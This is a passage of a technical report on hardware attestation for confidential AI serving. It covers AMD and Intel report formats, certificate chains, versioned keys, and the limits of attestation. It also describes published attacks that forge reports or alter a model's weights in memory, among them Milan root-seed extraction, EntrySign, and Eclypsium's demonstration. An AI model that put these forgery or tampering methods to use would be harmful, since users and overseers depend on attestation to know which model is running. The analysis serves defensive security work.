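The report lists four sets of firmware versions: the current ones, those in place when the guest launched, the minimum to which the platform can roll back, and those that determine the signing key. The latest report format also lists which security mitigations were active at launch and which are active now. This is more informative than a version number because a server can have new firmware installed without a particular mitigation switched on.

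The guest supplies 64 bytes of the report. AMD writes that a valid signature proves these bytes came from the guest that the report identifies. The guest can fill them with the hash of its public key, so that a user knows whose key they are encrypting to, or with a random number from the user, to prove that the report is fresh. If a statement is too long to fit, the guest can include its hash instead.

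An operator could use this field for the hash of a model's weights. The signature would show that the guest supplied the hash, but not that the hash is correct. If the measured program hashes the weights as it loads them, the field is good evidence of which model is running. If the program copies the hash from a settings file, the report looks the same but provides very little evidence of which model is running.

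Since late 2024 the specification has also let the host request a report on a guest. The secure processor fills the 64 bytes of such a report with zeroes, so the report cannot link a user's connection to the guest.

The guest's owner can have the secure processor check the measurement before the guest runs. The owner signs a small file called an identity block, which contains the expected digest and policy, and the secure processor aborts the launch if either differs. The report includes a hash of the owner's public key, so a verifier can accept any image that the owner has signed without knowing each image's digest. The verifier still has to look for that hash, because the hypervisor can leave the identity block out.

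### AMD's certificate chain

A verifier checks a report through a chain of three AMD keys. The first is the AMD Root Key (ARK), which the verifier already trusts. Asad and colleagues say AMD keeps it in hardware security modules, which are devices built to sign without releasing their keys. The ARK signs a certificate for an intermediate key, the ASK, which is different for each processor family. The ASK signs a certificate for the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which signs the reports. Each chip computes its own VCEK from its firmware versions and secrets that AMD fused into the silicon.

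The VCEK reveals which physical chip a guest is running on. Cloud providers that prefer to hide this can use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) instead. AMD's key service keeps a secret seed for each enrolled provider, derives the signing material from it, and encrypts that material so that only one particular chip can load it. A verifier can use either kind of key to confirm that AMD hardware signed the report. But because VLEKs are derived from seeds stored on AMD's servers, a break-in there could expose the signing keys for a provider's whole fleet without an attack on any chip.

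The host can also switch off signing with the chip's key. The report then arrives complete, with zeroes where the signature should be.

### Intel's quote and registers that change at run time

Intel spreads the work across several components:

1. The guest asks the TDX module for a report of its measurements and supplies 64 bytes of its own. The processor adds an authentication code that depends on a secret inside the chip. Only the same processor can check this code, so the report is no use yet to anyone elsewhere.
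2. The Quoting Enclave, an Intel program on the same server that runs under the company's older SGX technology, has the processor check the code. It then signs the contents with its attestation key, which produces the quote.
3. The Provisioning Certification Enclave, another Intel program, vouches for the attestation key by signing it with the Provisioning Certification Key. This key is specific to the processor and its security level.
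4. Intel's certificate for the Provisioning Certification Key leads up to Intel's root key.

A TDX guest therefore depends on SGX for its attestation, even if its owner never uses SGX for anything else. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes the Provisioning Certification Enclave as the "single source of trust" for both SGX and TDX.

TDX reports contain two kinds of measurement. The launch measurement works much like AMD's digest and never changes after launch. There are also four registers that the guest's software can extend while it runs:

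new value = SHA-384(old value, hash of the new item)

The guest's firmware might record the kernel in a register before starting it, and the kernel might then record a container or a settings file. Software can add to a register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so an attacker who gets in later cannot erase earlier entries. AMD's report has no such registers, so guests on AMD servers often use a virtual trusted platform module to get the same effect.

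The TDX module takes the launch measurement regardless of what the guest's software does, but the run-time registers contain only what that software records. The registers are therefore only as trustworthy as the first program in the chain, whose hash is in the launch measurement. If an attacker takes over a later program in the chain, it can stop recording new items, and the registers will look as though nothing more happened.

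### From a valid signature to a claim about running code

A valid signature shows only that somebody with the private key signed those exact bytes. Operators want to conclude something much stronger, namely that the stated code is running on a protected machine. To get there, one must also accept five premises:

- Only genuine hardware holds the signing key.
- Where a field is supposed to be a measurement, the hardware signs only what it measured.
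- The measurement covers everything that matters to the claim.
- No later change has defeated the measurement.
- The manufacturer certifies only the keys of its own genuine hardware.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the service provider must guarantee that the root of trust measures and signs correctly and has not leaked its key, because otherwise an attacker could forge the attestation document. Relying on the provider for this guarantee is awkward because it is one of the parties that attestation is meant to constrain. A provider renting out AMD or Intel servers can install updates and guard the building, but it cannot inspect how the manufacturer protects a key inside the chip.

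### Why a report cannot vouch for its own key

A single copy of the key outside the chip breaks the assumption that only genuine hardware holds it, and this has happened to both AMD and Intel. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP, that extracts the secret seed behind the signing keys. An attacker with the seed can sign a valid report for any firmware version, including versions the chip has never run. Chuang and colleagues obtained a Provisioning Certification Key from an Intel machine by eavesdropping on the memory bus. They used it to certify their own attestation keys without a Quoting Enclave, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report. The machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a verifier that required the latest patches would still have accepted the forgeries.

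A verifier cannot tell from an attestation report alone whether the signing key has been copied. An ordinary machine with a copied key can fill in every field as a genuine server running the approved image would, then sign the result. Any test the verifier applies to the report will give the same answer for both machines.

The same point can be put in terms of probability. Suppose a user starts out thinking there is a 90% chance that an operator is honest, a 9% chance that it is dishonest and has no stolen key, and a 1% chance that it is dishonest and has one. A valid report then arrives. An operator without a key could not have produced it, so that possibility drops out and the other two share the whole:

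P(honest) = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01) ≈ 98.9%

P(dishonest with a stolen key) = 0.01 / (0.90 + 0.01) ≈ 1.1%

These figures are invented, and they assume that an honest operator's report would always pass. The report lowers the chance of dishonesty from 10% to about 1%, but the odds between the honest operator and the one with the stolen key remain 90 to 1. More reports would not change them. To do that, the user needs evidence from another source, such as research on how hard the key is to steal or an inspection of the building.

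### Why a report cannot show that the hardware measured honestly

An attacker can get a false report without stealing the key, by making the chip sign something untrue. RMPocalypse did this by swapping in another VM's measurement.

An attestation report can't reliably show whether the hardware that produced it has been compromised, because the hardware's own firmware assembles the report. An attacker who controls that firmware could also falsify any field stating that the hardware is uncompromised. The report does contain firmware versions, which help a verifier reject firmware with known flaws. AMD tries to limit the problem by tying the signing key to the firmware version, so that old, flawed firmware cannot produce a new version's signature. Provided the seed stays secret, this protects against known flaws that AMD has fixed, but not against a flaw in the current version that AMD hasn't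 discovered.

If another component checked the secure processor, that component would need checking too. The chain must end at a part that nothing beneath it checks, called the root of trust. A report is evidence about the software above the root only if the root is sound, so it cannot be evidence that the root is sound.

### What the measurement leaves out

The measurement doesn't cover everything that matters if something outside the digest can change what the service does. Verifiers can investigate this more easily than they can inspect a chip, because much of what they need to examine is in the guest's code.

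When a guest boots directly from a kernel supplied by the host, the launch digest covers the guest's firmware, the kernel and its command line, the start-up disk image and the initial processor state, according to Asad and colleagues. It does not directly cover file systems that the guest mounts later or anything it downloads. Model weights normally arrive in one of these ways because they are too large to include in the launch image. If measured code checks each later item against a fixed hash before using it, the launch digest covers those items indirectly. Otherwise, an operator can replace the weights without changing the measurement, which breaks deployment integrity even if prompts stay confidential.

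The list of processor features is a less obvious gap. The guest checks the hypervisor's later answers against this list, but the digest records only the list's address and type, not its contents, which the hypervisor provides. The secure processor refuses entries that would put the guest in an insecure state, but according to AMD, the processor doesn't check entries outside two standard ranges. Two guests with the same measurement can therefore start with different feature lists.

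### What can change after the measurement

The secure processor completes the launch digest before the guest runs, so the measurement stays the same even if an attacker later takes over the guest. The flaw at NEAR AI was of this kind.

An attacker who breaks into the guest before it requests its report can put their own public key in the 64 bytes that the guest supplies, and the secure processor will sign it alongside the approved measurement. Users who check the report will then encrypt their prompts with the attacker's key. The signature still proves what AMD says it does, which is that the bytes came from that guest.

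The platform can also change after a report is made, as when the RMPocalypse attack switched on debug mode in a running guest. AMD lets the hypervisor replace part of the secure processor's firmware without stopping the guests, which helps operators install fixes quickly, so a morning report may not describe the firmware running that afternoon. A fresh report reveals changes that appear in one of its fields, such as a new firmware version, but not an exploit that leaves every field unchanged.

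### The manufacturer's word

The certificate chain ends with a company's statement that a key belongs to its hardware. That statement would be false if AMD or Intel certified a key that was not inside a genuine chip, either by mistake or under government compulsion, or if a thief certified one with a stolen signing key. The false certificate would still pass verification, which only confirms that the manufacturer's key signed it.

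Asad and colleagues divide trust in AMD into several parts. Users trust that nobody put a backdoor in the silicon during manufacture, that AMD keeps its root keys secure, that the secure processor's firmware has no exploitable flaw, and that AMD's distribution service supplies authentic certificates. Only the parts about root keys and certificates concern how honestly and carefully AMD certifies keys. A manufacturer can be careful about which keys it certifies and still sell a chip that leaks them, as happened with Milan.

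Users have some reason to expect the manufacturer to issue honest certificates. It sells the same chips to many competing customers, and a proven false certificate would damage the whole product line. Its interests also differ from the cloud provider's, which is why its signature is useful. But users are still trusting a company, and they have to weigh these reasons as they would for any other supplier.

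### Could formal proof remove the dependence?

Researchers try to prove attestation protocols correct with automated tools such as ProVerif and Tamarin. They specify the messages each party sends and assume an attacker who can intercept, alter and replay all of them. The tool then searches for a sequence of messages that leads a verifier to accept something false, or proves that none exists within the model.

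Formal analysis of an attestation protocol can reveal real mistakes, such as a failure to tie a report to the encrypted connection on which it arrives, which would let an attacker forward a genuine report from another machine. But a typical theorem assumes that the signing key is secret and that the device follows its specification, including measuring correctly, and concludes that a verifier accepts only true measurements. A correct proof of AMD's protocol would therefore not rule out the extraction of the Milan seed, because the researchers broke the chip, not the protocol.

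Verifying the firmware would do more, since it could show that the code measures and signs correctly. The proof of the seL4 kernel suggests that this is feasible for small programs. Verification would still depend on assumptions about the silicon that runs the firmware, and a user would need some reason other than the chip's own report to believe that the chip in the server contained the verified firmware.

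### Would open hardware help?

Another reply is to publish the design. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, and Keystone is an open framework for trusted execution on RISC-V processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* unintentionally makes a fairly good case for openness. AMD publishes nothing about how it protects the seed, so the researchers had to reverse-engineer the mechanism. They found that AMD had stopped software from reading the fuses that hold critical secrets but had not properly stopped it from writing to them. Milan had been on sale for about five years by then, and reviewers with access to the design might have noticed the flaw earlier.

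Publishing a chip's design helps much more with finding design errors than with proving what is in a particular server. Anyone can rebuild open-source software and compare hashes, but there is no equivalent check for a chip. Engineers can take one apart and photograph its layers, but this destroys the chip and reveals little about the next one off the line. Someone also has to put a secret in each chip and certify the matching public key, and outsiders cannot observe that step by reading the design. An open chip would therefore give users more reason to believe that the hardware measures correctly, but they would still depend on the factory and the certifier.

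### Do several roots of trust make a report safer?

The most promising reply is to require evidence from several manufacturers. If a forger had to break two independent roots, and each had a 1% chance of being broken, the chance of success would be:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

The calculation applies only if each root vouches for the same fact, so that one sound root is enough to expose a lie. AI servers usually produce a processor report and a GPU report, which looks like this arrangement but is not. The processor's report covers the virtual machine and the GPU's report covers the GPU. The claim about the whole service needs both to be true, so a second root adds a second way to fail:

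1 − 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 2%

Chuang and colleagues showed that the GPU's evidence can add little once the processor's has failed. Along with their forged TDX attestation, they presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. The two applications they tested passed NVIDIA's attestation while the workloads ran with no TEE protection. The attack did not break the GPU's root of trust, because the attestation came from a real GPU other than the one running the workloads.

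Running the same request on an AMD machine and an Intel machine and comparing the answers would better protect deployment integrity, because an operator who wanted to substitute a model would have to defeat both. This roughly doubles the cost, and small differences in arithmetic between the machines can make the answers differ even when both run the correct model. It also weakens confidentiality, because both machines hold the prompt unencrypted and an attacker needs to break only one of them to read it.

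Independence is also hard to achieve, because chips from different vendors can share a weakness. The memory-bus technique that yielded Intel's key also recovered signing keys from a program inside an AMD confidential VM, since both companies use deterministic memory encryption. A second root of trust is most useful when it relies on something the first does not, such as evidence about where the server is and who can reach it.

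## Firmware beneath the report and keys tied to its version

Firmware carries out most of the steps that produce an attestation report. On an AMD server, the program that signs the report can run only after other programs have started and loaded it. A flaw in any of these programs can make the report false. Manufacturers regularly find such flaws and release new versions, so a verifier needs to know which version produced a report. It also needs some assurance that an attacker cannot pass off an old version as a new one.

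### Which firmware the report relies on

An AMD server starts by running the secure processor's boot code, which AMD builds into the chip's read-only memory. The boot code loads the bootloader from a flash chip on the motherboard, checks AMD's signature on it and runs it. The bootloader loads AMD's modules for setting up the hardware, including the memory, and then the SEV firmware, which manages the guests' keys and produces reports. As *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* explains, the SEV firmware runs with few privileges and asks the bootloader, which stays in memory, to carry out sensitive operations. An attacker who controls the bootloader can therefore control what the SEV firmware does.

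Microcode runs on the main cores and tells the processor how to carry out its more complicated instructions. Manufacturers also use it to fix faults in chips they have already sold. A guest's isolation depends on microcode too. In the CacheWarp attack, for example, a faulty implementation of one instruction let the host revert parts of a guest's state to earlier values.

Intel processors do the equivalent work on their main cores. The processor checks Intel's signature on a first loader, which installs a second, smaller one in protected memory. The second loader checks Intel's signature on the TDX module and starts it. Both loaders and the module run on top of the processor's microcode.

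| Component | Who signs it | Can it change after manufacture? |
|---|---|---|
| AMD boot code | Nobody, because it is part of the chip | No |
| AMD secure-processor bootloader | AMD | Yes, with a restart |
| AMD SEV firmware | AMD | Yes, even while the server is running |
| AMD microcode | AMD | Yes, even while the server is running |
| Intel microcode | Intel | Yes, through updates that override what is built into the chip |
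| Intel TDX loader | Intel | Yes |
| Intel TDX module | Intel | Yes |

The operator installs these updates but cannot substitute its own, because the chip runs only code signed by the manufacturer. On AMD servers, the operator usually writes a new firmware image to the motherboard's flash chip, and the update takes effect at the next restart.

These programs contain ordinary programming mistakes. AMD and Google audited the secure processor's firmware before the first release of SEV-SNP and found several vulnerabilities. After AMD published part of the source code in 2023, the researcher Tom Dohrmann found more, including typing errors and missing checks on input.

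### The rollback problem

After a manufacturer fixes a firmware flaw, its signatures on earlier releases remain valid. An attacker who controls the host can write an earlier release back to flash memory and run it if the chip accepts that version.

Suppose version 5 of some firmware has a flaw that lets the host run its own code on the secure processor, and AMD has fixed it by version 8. A careful user accepts only reports with 8 or higher in the version field. A malicious host reinstalls version 5, exploits the flaw and takes control of the program that fills in the report, which can then write "8" in that field. If the chip uses the same signing key for every version, the signature will be valid and the user will accept the report.

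AMD's earlier technologies, SEV and SEV-ES, had this weakness. Each chip had a single, permanent attestation key, and only a field in the report distinguished one firmware version from another. Researchers showed in 2019 that an attacker could downgrade the firmware, extract the key and forge reports for any version. Later firmware updates could not fix this because they did not change the key.

With SEV-SNP, AMD let operators install older firmware but tried to stop them from hiding that they had done so. A chip could instead block older firmware, for example by burning a fuse with each update. But operators sometimes need to go back when an update causes trouble, and blocking this can leave them with a server that doesn't work.

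Intel handles the TDX module's version differently. The module supplies the guest's measurements, but the processor supplies the module's identity and version when it authenticates the report. An attacker who takes over an old module can therefore lie about the guest but not about which module is running. This protection depends on the microcode beneath the module, and Intel ties the key that certifies attestation keys to the processor's security level.

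### A different key for each version

AMD gives the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode each a security version number between 0 and 255, which it raises when it fixes a security flaw. The secure processor derives its signing key, the VCEK, from these numbers and a secret 256-bit root seed in the chip's fuses.

The derivation relies on a hash function, H, which is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. The root seed serves as the seed for version 255, the highest possible, and each hash gives the seed for the version below:

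s₂₅₅ = root seed

sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

The seed for version 8 is therefore the root seed hashed 247 times, and the seed for version 5 is the root seed hashed 250 times. Anyone who has the version 8 seed can reach version 5 with three more hashes:

s₅ = H(H(H(s₈)))

Someone with only the version 5 seed would have to undo three hashes to get the version 8 seed, and nobody knows a practical way to undo even one.

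| Seed the attacker holds | Can sign as version 5 | Can sign as version 8 | Can sign as version 9 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Version 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Root seed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When the server starts, the boot code computes the seed for the installed bootloader's version. It then erases the seeds for higher versions and blocks further reading of the root seed until the next power cycle. It starts the bootloader only after these steps, and the bootloader never receives the root seed.

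The attacker with the flawed version 5 can still write "8" in the report. But the user, seeing "8", obtains AMD's certificate for that chip at version 8. The public key in that certificate doesn't match the version 5 signature, so the check fails.

AMD deliberately made it possible to derive old keys from new ones. An operator partway through updating a fleet can have the newer servers sign as the older version, so that users see the same version on all of them. This doesn't weaken security as long as users set a minimum version. If researchers find a flaw in version 8, an attacker may be able to sign as any version up to 8, but a user who requires version 9 will reject all of those signatures.

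The check is slightly harder in practice because each of the three layers has its own chain. The seed that the bootloader receives starts a second chain for the SEV firmware, and the result of that chain starts a third for the microcode. An attacker who takes over a version 5 bootloader has that seed, so they can derive a key for any version of the SEV firmware or microcode, but not for a later bootloader. A user who required the latest SEV firmware and microcode but ignored the bootloader's version would accept a report forged with such a key.

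### How Milan's root seed came out

The scheme depends on keeping the root seed inside the chip. In May 2026, Muyan Shen and Yu Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published an attack that extracted the seed from EPYC Milan by software alone. Their test machine had an EPYC 7413 processor on a Tyan motherboard and ran Ubuntu 22.04. They wrote firmware to the flash chip through the server's management controller, so they did not need to open the case or attach a probe.

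Shen and Qin used a design flaw they call MilanLaunchy to run their own code on the secure processor. That code then recovered the seed through a second design flaw, BadFuse.

MilanLaunchy comes from a change in what AMD signed. AMD used to distribute some of its firmware in encrypted form, and the secure processor decrypted it before running it. On the first Zen processors, AMD's signature covered the decrypted firmware, so the signature check would fail if decryption produced anything unexpected. On Milan, the signature covered the encrypted firmware. An attacker who can change the decryption key can therefore alter the decrypted code without changing the signed file, and the signature check still passes.

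AMD had put an authentication code on the decryption key, meant to prevent anyone from changing it. The same secret is used to create and check these codes, and every Milan processor contains it, so anyone who extracts it from one chip can create valid codes for all of them.

AMD disclosed this flaw in a 2021 bulletin without technical detail. The public record, CIRCL's *cve-2021-26315* (2021), describes it as insufficient verification of the decrypted image. The faulty check is in the boot code, which AMD cannot change in chips it has sold. AMD instead stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the bootloader's security version number.

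Shen and Qin acknowledge that this fix was sound. Milan's boot code accepts old bootloaders, so an attacker can still downgrade the server and run their own code on the secure processor. However, the attacker's code receives only the seed for the lowest version, and the hash chain keeps the attacker from computing the seeds for later ones. This flaw alone therefore posed no threat to a user who required an up-to-date bootloader.

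BadFuse removed that protection. AMD had correctly blocked software from reading the root seed after start-up, and every attempt to read the fuses that hold it returned zeroes. But the bootloader is allowed to write to fuses through separate circuitry, so that motherboard makers can permanently tie a processor to their own firmware by burning a few of them. The same circuitry also accepted commands to write to the root seed's fuses. Milan has an error-correcting code and a checksum that could have detected such changes, but AMD had left both switched off for the seed on the chips that Shen and Qin examined.

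Shen and Qin found two independent ways to recover a secret that software could not read, and both required only the ability to write to the fuses. One relies on an undocumented feature that lets a value in the fuses replace AMD's public key as the basis for checking firmware.

### What a stolen seed allows

An attacker who has the root seed can sign reports even for versions that AMD has not released yet, so raising the minimum version does not block forged reports. For an AI service, this defeats both confidentiality and deployment integrity. A key server that checks only the report will send the key for the model's weights to the attacker's machine, which can run without isolation and answer users' prompts with any model.

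Each chip has its own root seed, so the attacker has to extract one from a particular processor. One seed is enough because the attacker can then forge reports on any computer, and these continue to work after the processor has left the data centre. The attacker needs full control of the host and its firmware, which a dishonest operator already has.

Cloud providers still have this problem if they sign with a VLEK, a provider-wide key, instead of the chip's own key, the VCEK. The chip receives the VLEK through a channel that the VCEK protects, and Shen and Qin write that the VLEK therefore inherits the VCEK's security guarantees.

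Robert Buhren and colleagues had already extracted these seeds from the first three Zen generations in 2021, using a physical attack. They disturbed the processor's voltage supply during start-up so that it accepted their firmware. The 2026 attack uses only software on the host, so unlike the 2021 attack, it falls within the threat model.

### AMD's reply and the later generations

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD asked them to keep it secret until 24 February, then extended the embargo to 12 May because the flaw also affects some of its Threadripper PRO workstation processors. Shen and Qin reported BadFuse on 8 April. In a reply of 29 April, which they reprint in an appendix, AMD said its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary". AMD's reason was that the attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

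This dependence does not make the attack less serious for Milan's users. AMD introduced versioned keys so that a break-in on old firmware would not endanger the keys of newer firmware. BadFuse lets an attacker who breaks into old firmware obtain every key, and the old firmware will always be available.

AMD's public notice, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), has a similar gap. It describes a "legacy attack" that is "not possible on modern firmware", starting with release 1.0.0.3 of Milan's platform firmware. (The 2021 record puts the fix one release later, at 1.0.0.4.) The claim is true of a server running modern firmware, but an attacker who controls the host chooses which firmware the server runs. The notice doesn't mention the fuses.

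Threadripper PRO 59x5WX processors have the same faulty boot code and no versioned keys. AMD advises their owners to protect the flash chip against unauthorised changes. Shen and Qin also warn of a supply-chain risk for Milan server owners who don't use SEV-SNP. Someone could plant altered firmware in a machine before delivery, and the machine would still start normally.

MilanLaunchy does not work on Zen 4 and Zen 5. AMD still signs the encrypted firmware for these processors, but the signed header also contains a hash of the decrypted version. Shen and Qin demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan, so their results do not establish whether AMD protects the fuses of later chips against writing. To test this, a researcher would first need another way to run code on the secure processor.

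Someone with physical access may be able to run arbitrary code in AMD's SEV firmware. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed that academic researchers had reported problems that could allow this on Milan, Genoa and Turin, the three main server generations with SEV-SNP. AMD said the attack was outside its threat model but released fixes. Nobody has publicly shown that the attack can be used to obtain the root seed on Genoa or Turin.

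For future chips, Shen and Qin recommend write protection for the seed's fuses, mandatory error checks and no option to replace AMD's public key. They also consider deriving the signing key from a hash of the firmware instead of from its version number. Altered firmware would then get a different key even if it claimed the right version. But AMD could no longer release several builds under one version number, and new firmware could no longer sign as an old version.

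### The microcode signature flaw

Milan's boot code checked a valid signature against the wrong thing. In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed a flaw in the microcode signature check itself (CVE-2024-56161).

A digital signature normally covers a short hash of a file instead of the whole file. This is safe only if nobody can construct a second file with the same hash, since the signature would then be valid for both. For its microcode updates, AMD had used CMAC instead of a proper hash function. CMAC is secure as long as its key is secret, but anyone who knows the key can easily construct different files that produce the same output. Every processor has to contain the key to check updates, and AMD had used an example key from a published standard.

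An attacker with administrator rights on the host could therefore write microcode that the processor accepted as AMD's. The researchers demonstrated this by making the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. A change like that could make a confidential VM's encryption keys predictable without altering the measured software.

The flaw, which its discoverers named EntrySign, affected four generations of server processors from Naples to Genoa, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability*. Two of these, Milan and Genoa, support SEV-SNP.

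AMD was able to fix EntrySign because it could replace the faulty check. The new microcode uses a stronger hash, and the secure processor installs it before the main cores can load anything else. AMD also raised the security version numbers, so a user can tell from the report whether a server has the fix. AMD cannot replace Milan's boot code or fuses in this way.

### Which host firmware is outside the trusted computing base

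SEV-SNP and TDX treat most of a server's other firmware as hostile, including the motherboard firmware (UEFI or BIOS) and the firmware of disks and network cards. The same applies to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators control the server remotely.

Excluding the BMC is a considerable gain, because on an ordinary server whoever controls the BMC can take over everything that runs there. NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 servers use one, warns that BMCs often run outside the usual security monitoring and rely on third-party firmware, and that a compromise can be difficult or impossible to detect.

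A guest also has its own UEFI firmware, which starts its operating system and is separate from the motherboard's UEFI firmware. The guest's firmware belongs to the trusted computing base, and the launch measurement covers it.

Some motherboard makers use AMD's Platform Secure Boot to restrict a processor to firmware they have signed, but Shen and Qin report that most leave it off. They point out that leaving it off does not affect SEV-SNP's guarantees, because the design already assumes that the motherboard firmware is malicious.

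Untrusted firmware can still affect a guest in several ways, and in each case some trusted component has to catch the problem:

- The motherboard's flash chip holds the secure processor's bootloader as well as the UEFI firmware. Anyone who can rewrite it can choose which signed release runs, and only the version-specific keys expose that choice.
- UEFI sets the data routes that the Fabricked attack abused, so the secure processor has to check them.
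- The host gives the guest ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware and can contain small programs for the guest's kernel to run. The launch measurement leaves them out, and Takekoshi and colleagues used them in 2025 to run their own code inside a guest's kernel.
- Each memory module reports its own size. In the BadRAM attack, a module claimed twice its real capacity, which gave the host a second address for protected memory. Asad and colleagues write that AMD's firmware now looks for such duplicates at start-up, and that the attestation report shows whether it completed the check.

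The ACPI problem is the most awkward of these for a verifier because the guest can run code that the operator supplied even when the processor, the secure processor and the measurement all work as designed. The guest's software has to restrict which code it accepts, so a verifier needs to know whether the measured image does this.

Firmware inside the GPU belongs to the trusted computing base whenever the GPU handles unencrypted prompts or weights.

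### A demonstration on a running model

Most attacks on firmware end with a stolen key or a forged report. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the security company's October 2026 demonstration with NVIDIA, which showed the effect of a firmware attack on a model's answers.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that Eclypsium researchers remotely changed a model's weights in two scenarios. In one, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate medical help. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would notice nothing. The researchers used NVIDIA's platform, but Eclypsium said that other hardware was vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

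Smaller changes might be harder to notice. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes Eclypsium's warning that an attacker could bias a coding model towards weaker certificate checks or unsafe libraries. Eclypsium lists firmware, memory controllers, management processors and attached devices among the layers that control a running model. Geller describes the host machine as the easiest target.

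Eclypsium calls the problem an "integrity gap" between the files that an operator verified and the state that is producing answers, according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). The attacker changed only the copy of the weights in memory, so an operator could check the hash of the copy on disk every hour and always find it correct. An attestation report has the same limitation because it records what the guest loaded.

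NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. This is a good answer to the easiest route of attack, provided the operator uses those protections. A confidential VM stops the host's operating system from writing to the guest's memory, and a GPU in confidential mode is meant to do the same for its own memory. The demonstration is therefore partly an argument for confidential computing. But these protections do not help against an attacker who controls the secure processor's firmware or the microcode, because that code enforces them. Such an attacker could make the same change to the weights while the report continued to show the approved measurement.

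### How a vendor recovers from a flaw

Recovery from a firmware flaw normally takes four steps. AMD fixes the code and raises the security version number. A server that installs the new release derives a new signing key from its root seed, so no one has to send it a secret. AMD's key service provides a certificate for that chip at the new version. Users then raise the minimum version they accept, which excludes servers that have not been updated and any keys an attacker might have taken from them.

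AMD's old certificates remain valid statements about old firmware, and users stop accepting that firmware, so AMD does not have to revoke the certificates. Intel calls its own process TCB recovery. It publishes a signed list showing which combinations of versions are up to date and which are not, and issues new certificates for the new security level.

AMD sends platform firmware to the motherboard and server makers, who build their own updates from it, and the operator then has to restart its servers to install them. Users who raise their minimum firmware version too early lock out honest operators who are still waiting for an update, while those who wait longer accept servers with a publicly known flaw.

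Users also have to know which version numbers to require. In a May 2026 bulletin, AMD lists the release that fixes each flaw and the version values a user should expect in the attestation report. One of the many such flaws, listed in a February 2026 AMD bulletin, is in an on-chip debugging interface. It has a severity of 8.7 out of 10 and could let a privileged attacker switch the interface on and compromise data.

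AMD does not always raise the version number when it fixes a flaw. Its Milan fix for the code-execution problem it disclosed in August 2026 left the bootloader's number unchanged, and AMD told users to check a bit in the report's platform information instead. AMD's May bulletin has a separate column for such mitigation flags.

A flag is weaker evidence than a version number because the signing key does not depend on it. Suppose two builds of a bootloader have the same version number, but only the newer one fixes a flaw. The boot code gives both builds the same seed, so an attacker who exploits the older build could set the flag in a forged report and sign it with a key that AMD's certificate confirms. The flag therefore shows when an honest operator has not yet installed the update, but it does not reliably expose a dishonest operator who has already used the flaw.

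AMD released the fixes for its main server processors between 10 November and 15 December 2025, about eight months before the August notice. The delay gave operators time to install them before attackers learned of the problem, but during those months users had no notice that they should check for the fix.

### When the flaw is in the silicon

A flaw in a chip's boot code or fuses lasts as long as the chip does. Whether the vendor can recover depends on what the flaw exposes.

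With MilanLaunchy alone, an attacker gained only the keys for the oldest firmware, because the boot code still protected the root seed. The flaw remained in every chip, but AMD could make it irrelevant to users who checked version numbers and refused that firmware.

BadFuse exposes the root seed itself, and new firmware cannot fix this. AMD could release a Milan bootloader that refuses to write to the fuses, but the attacker would install an older one that still writes to them. Even if AMD found a way to give each chip a new seed, the attacker could extract it the same way.

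The remaining tool is revocation, which works poorly here. AMD could revoke a chip's certificates if it learned that someone had stolen the chip's seed. But the forged reports show no sign of the theft, so AMD would have to learn of it another way, such as from a police investigation or a leaked key. AMD could instead revoke the intermediate key that certifies all Milan processors. That would stop the forgeries, but it would also stop attestation on every uncompromised Milan server.

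Users can make that decision themselves by refusing reports from Milan processors and accepting only later generations, which is safer for anyone who does not trust the operator. A company that owns its Milan servers, or rents them from a provider it already trusts, can reasonably keep using them, since SEV-SNP still makes it harder for other customers and outside hackers to reach a guest's memory. But that company's assurance that the stated model is running depends on who has controlled the server since it was installed.

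## Bringing the GPU inside the protected boundary

A confidential VM protects a prompt only while the prompt is inside the processor or the VM's private memory. A large model does most of its computation on a GPU, a separate chip with its own memory, firmware and debugging features. The weights stay unencrypted in the GPU's memory for as long as the service runs, together with users' prompts and the model's intermediate results.

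On an ordinary server, the host's administrators can read and change the GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU. They could copy or replace the model's weights without touching the confidential VM. Recording the traffic can also be enough to recover a model. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that reconstructed models by eavesdropping on memory and PCIe connections.

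NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and kept it in the Blackwell generation (including the B200 and B300). The mode turns most of the GPU's memory into a protected region that the host cannot access. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes this as memory encryption, but *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) says the GPU relies on a firewall and leaves the data in the region unencrypted. The memory chips are inside the GPU's package, so reading them directly would take a sophisticated physical attack. NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), puts such attacks out of scope.

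### How the GPU starts and gets its keys

The operator turns the mode on with a setting that takes effect when the GPU next resets. On Hopper, the GPU then starts in stages, and each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next:

1. Read-only code in a small security processor checks and starts that processor's firmware. On some boards a separate controller checks the firmware as well.
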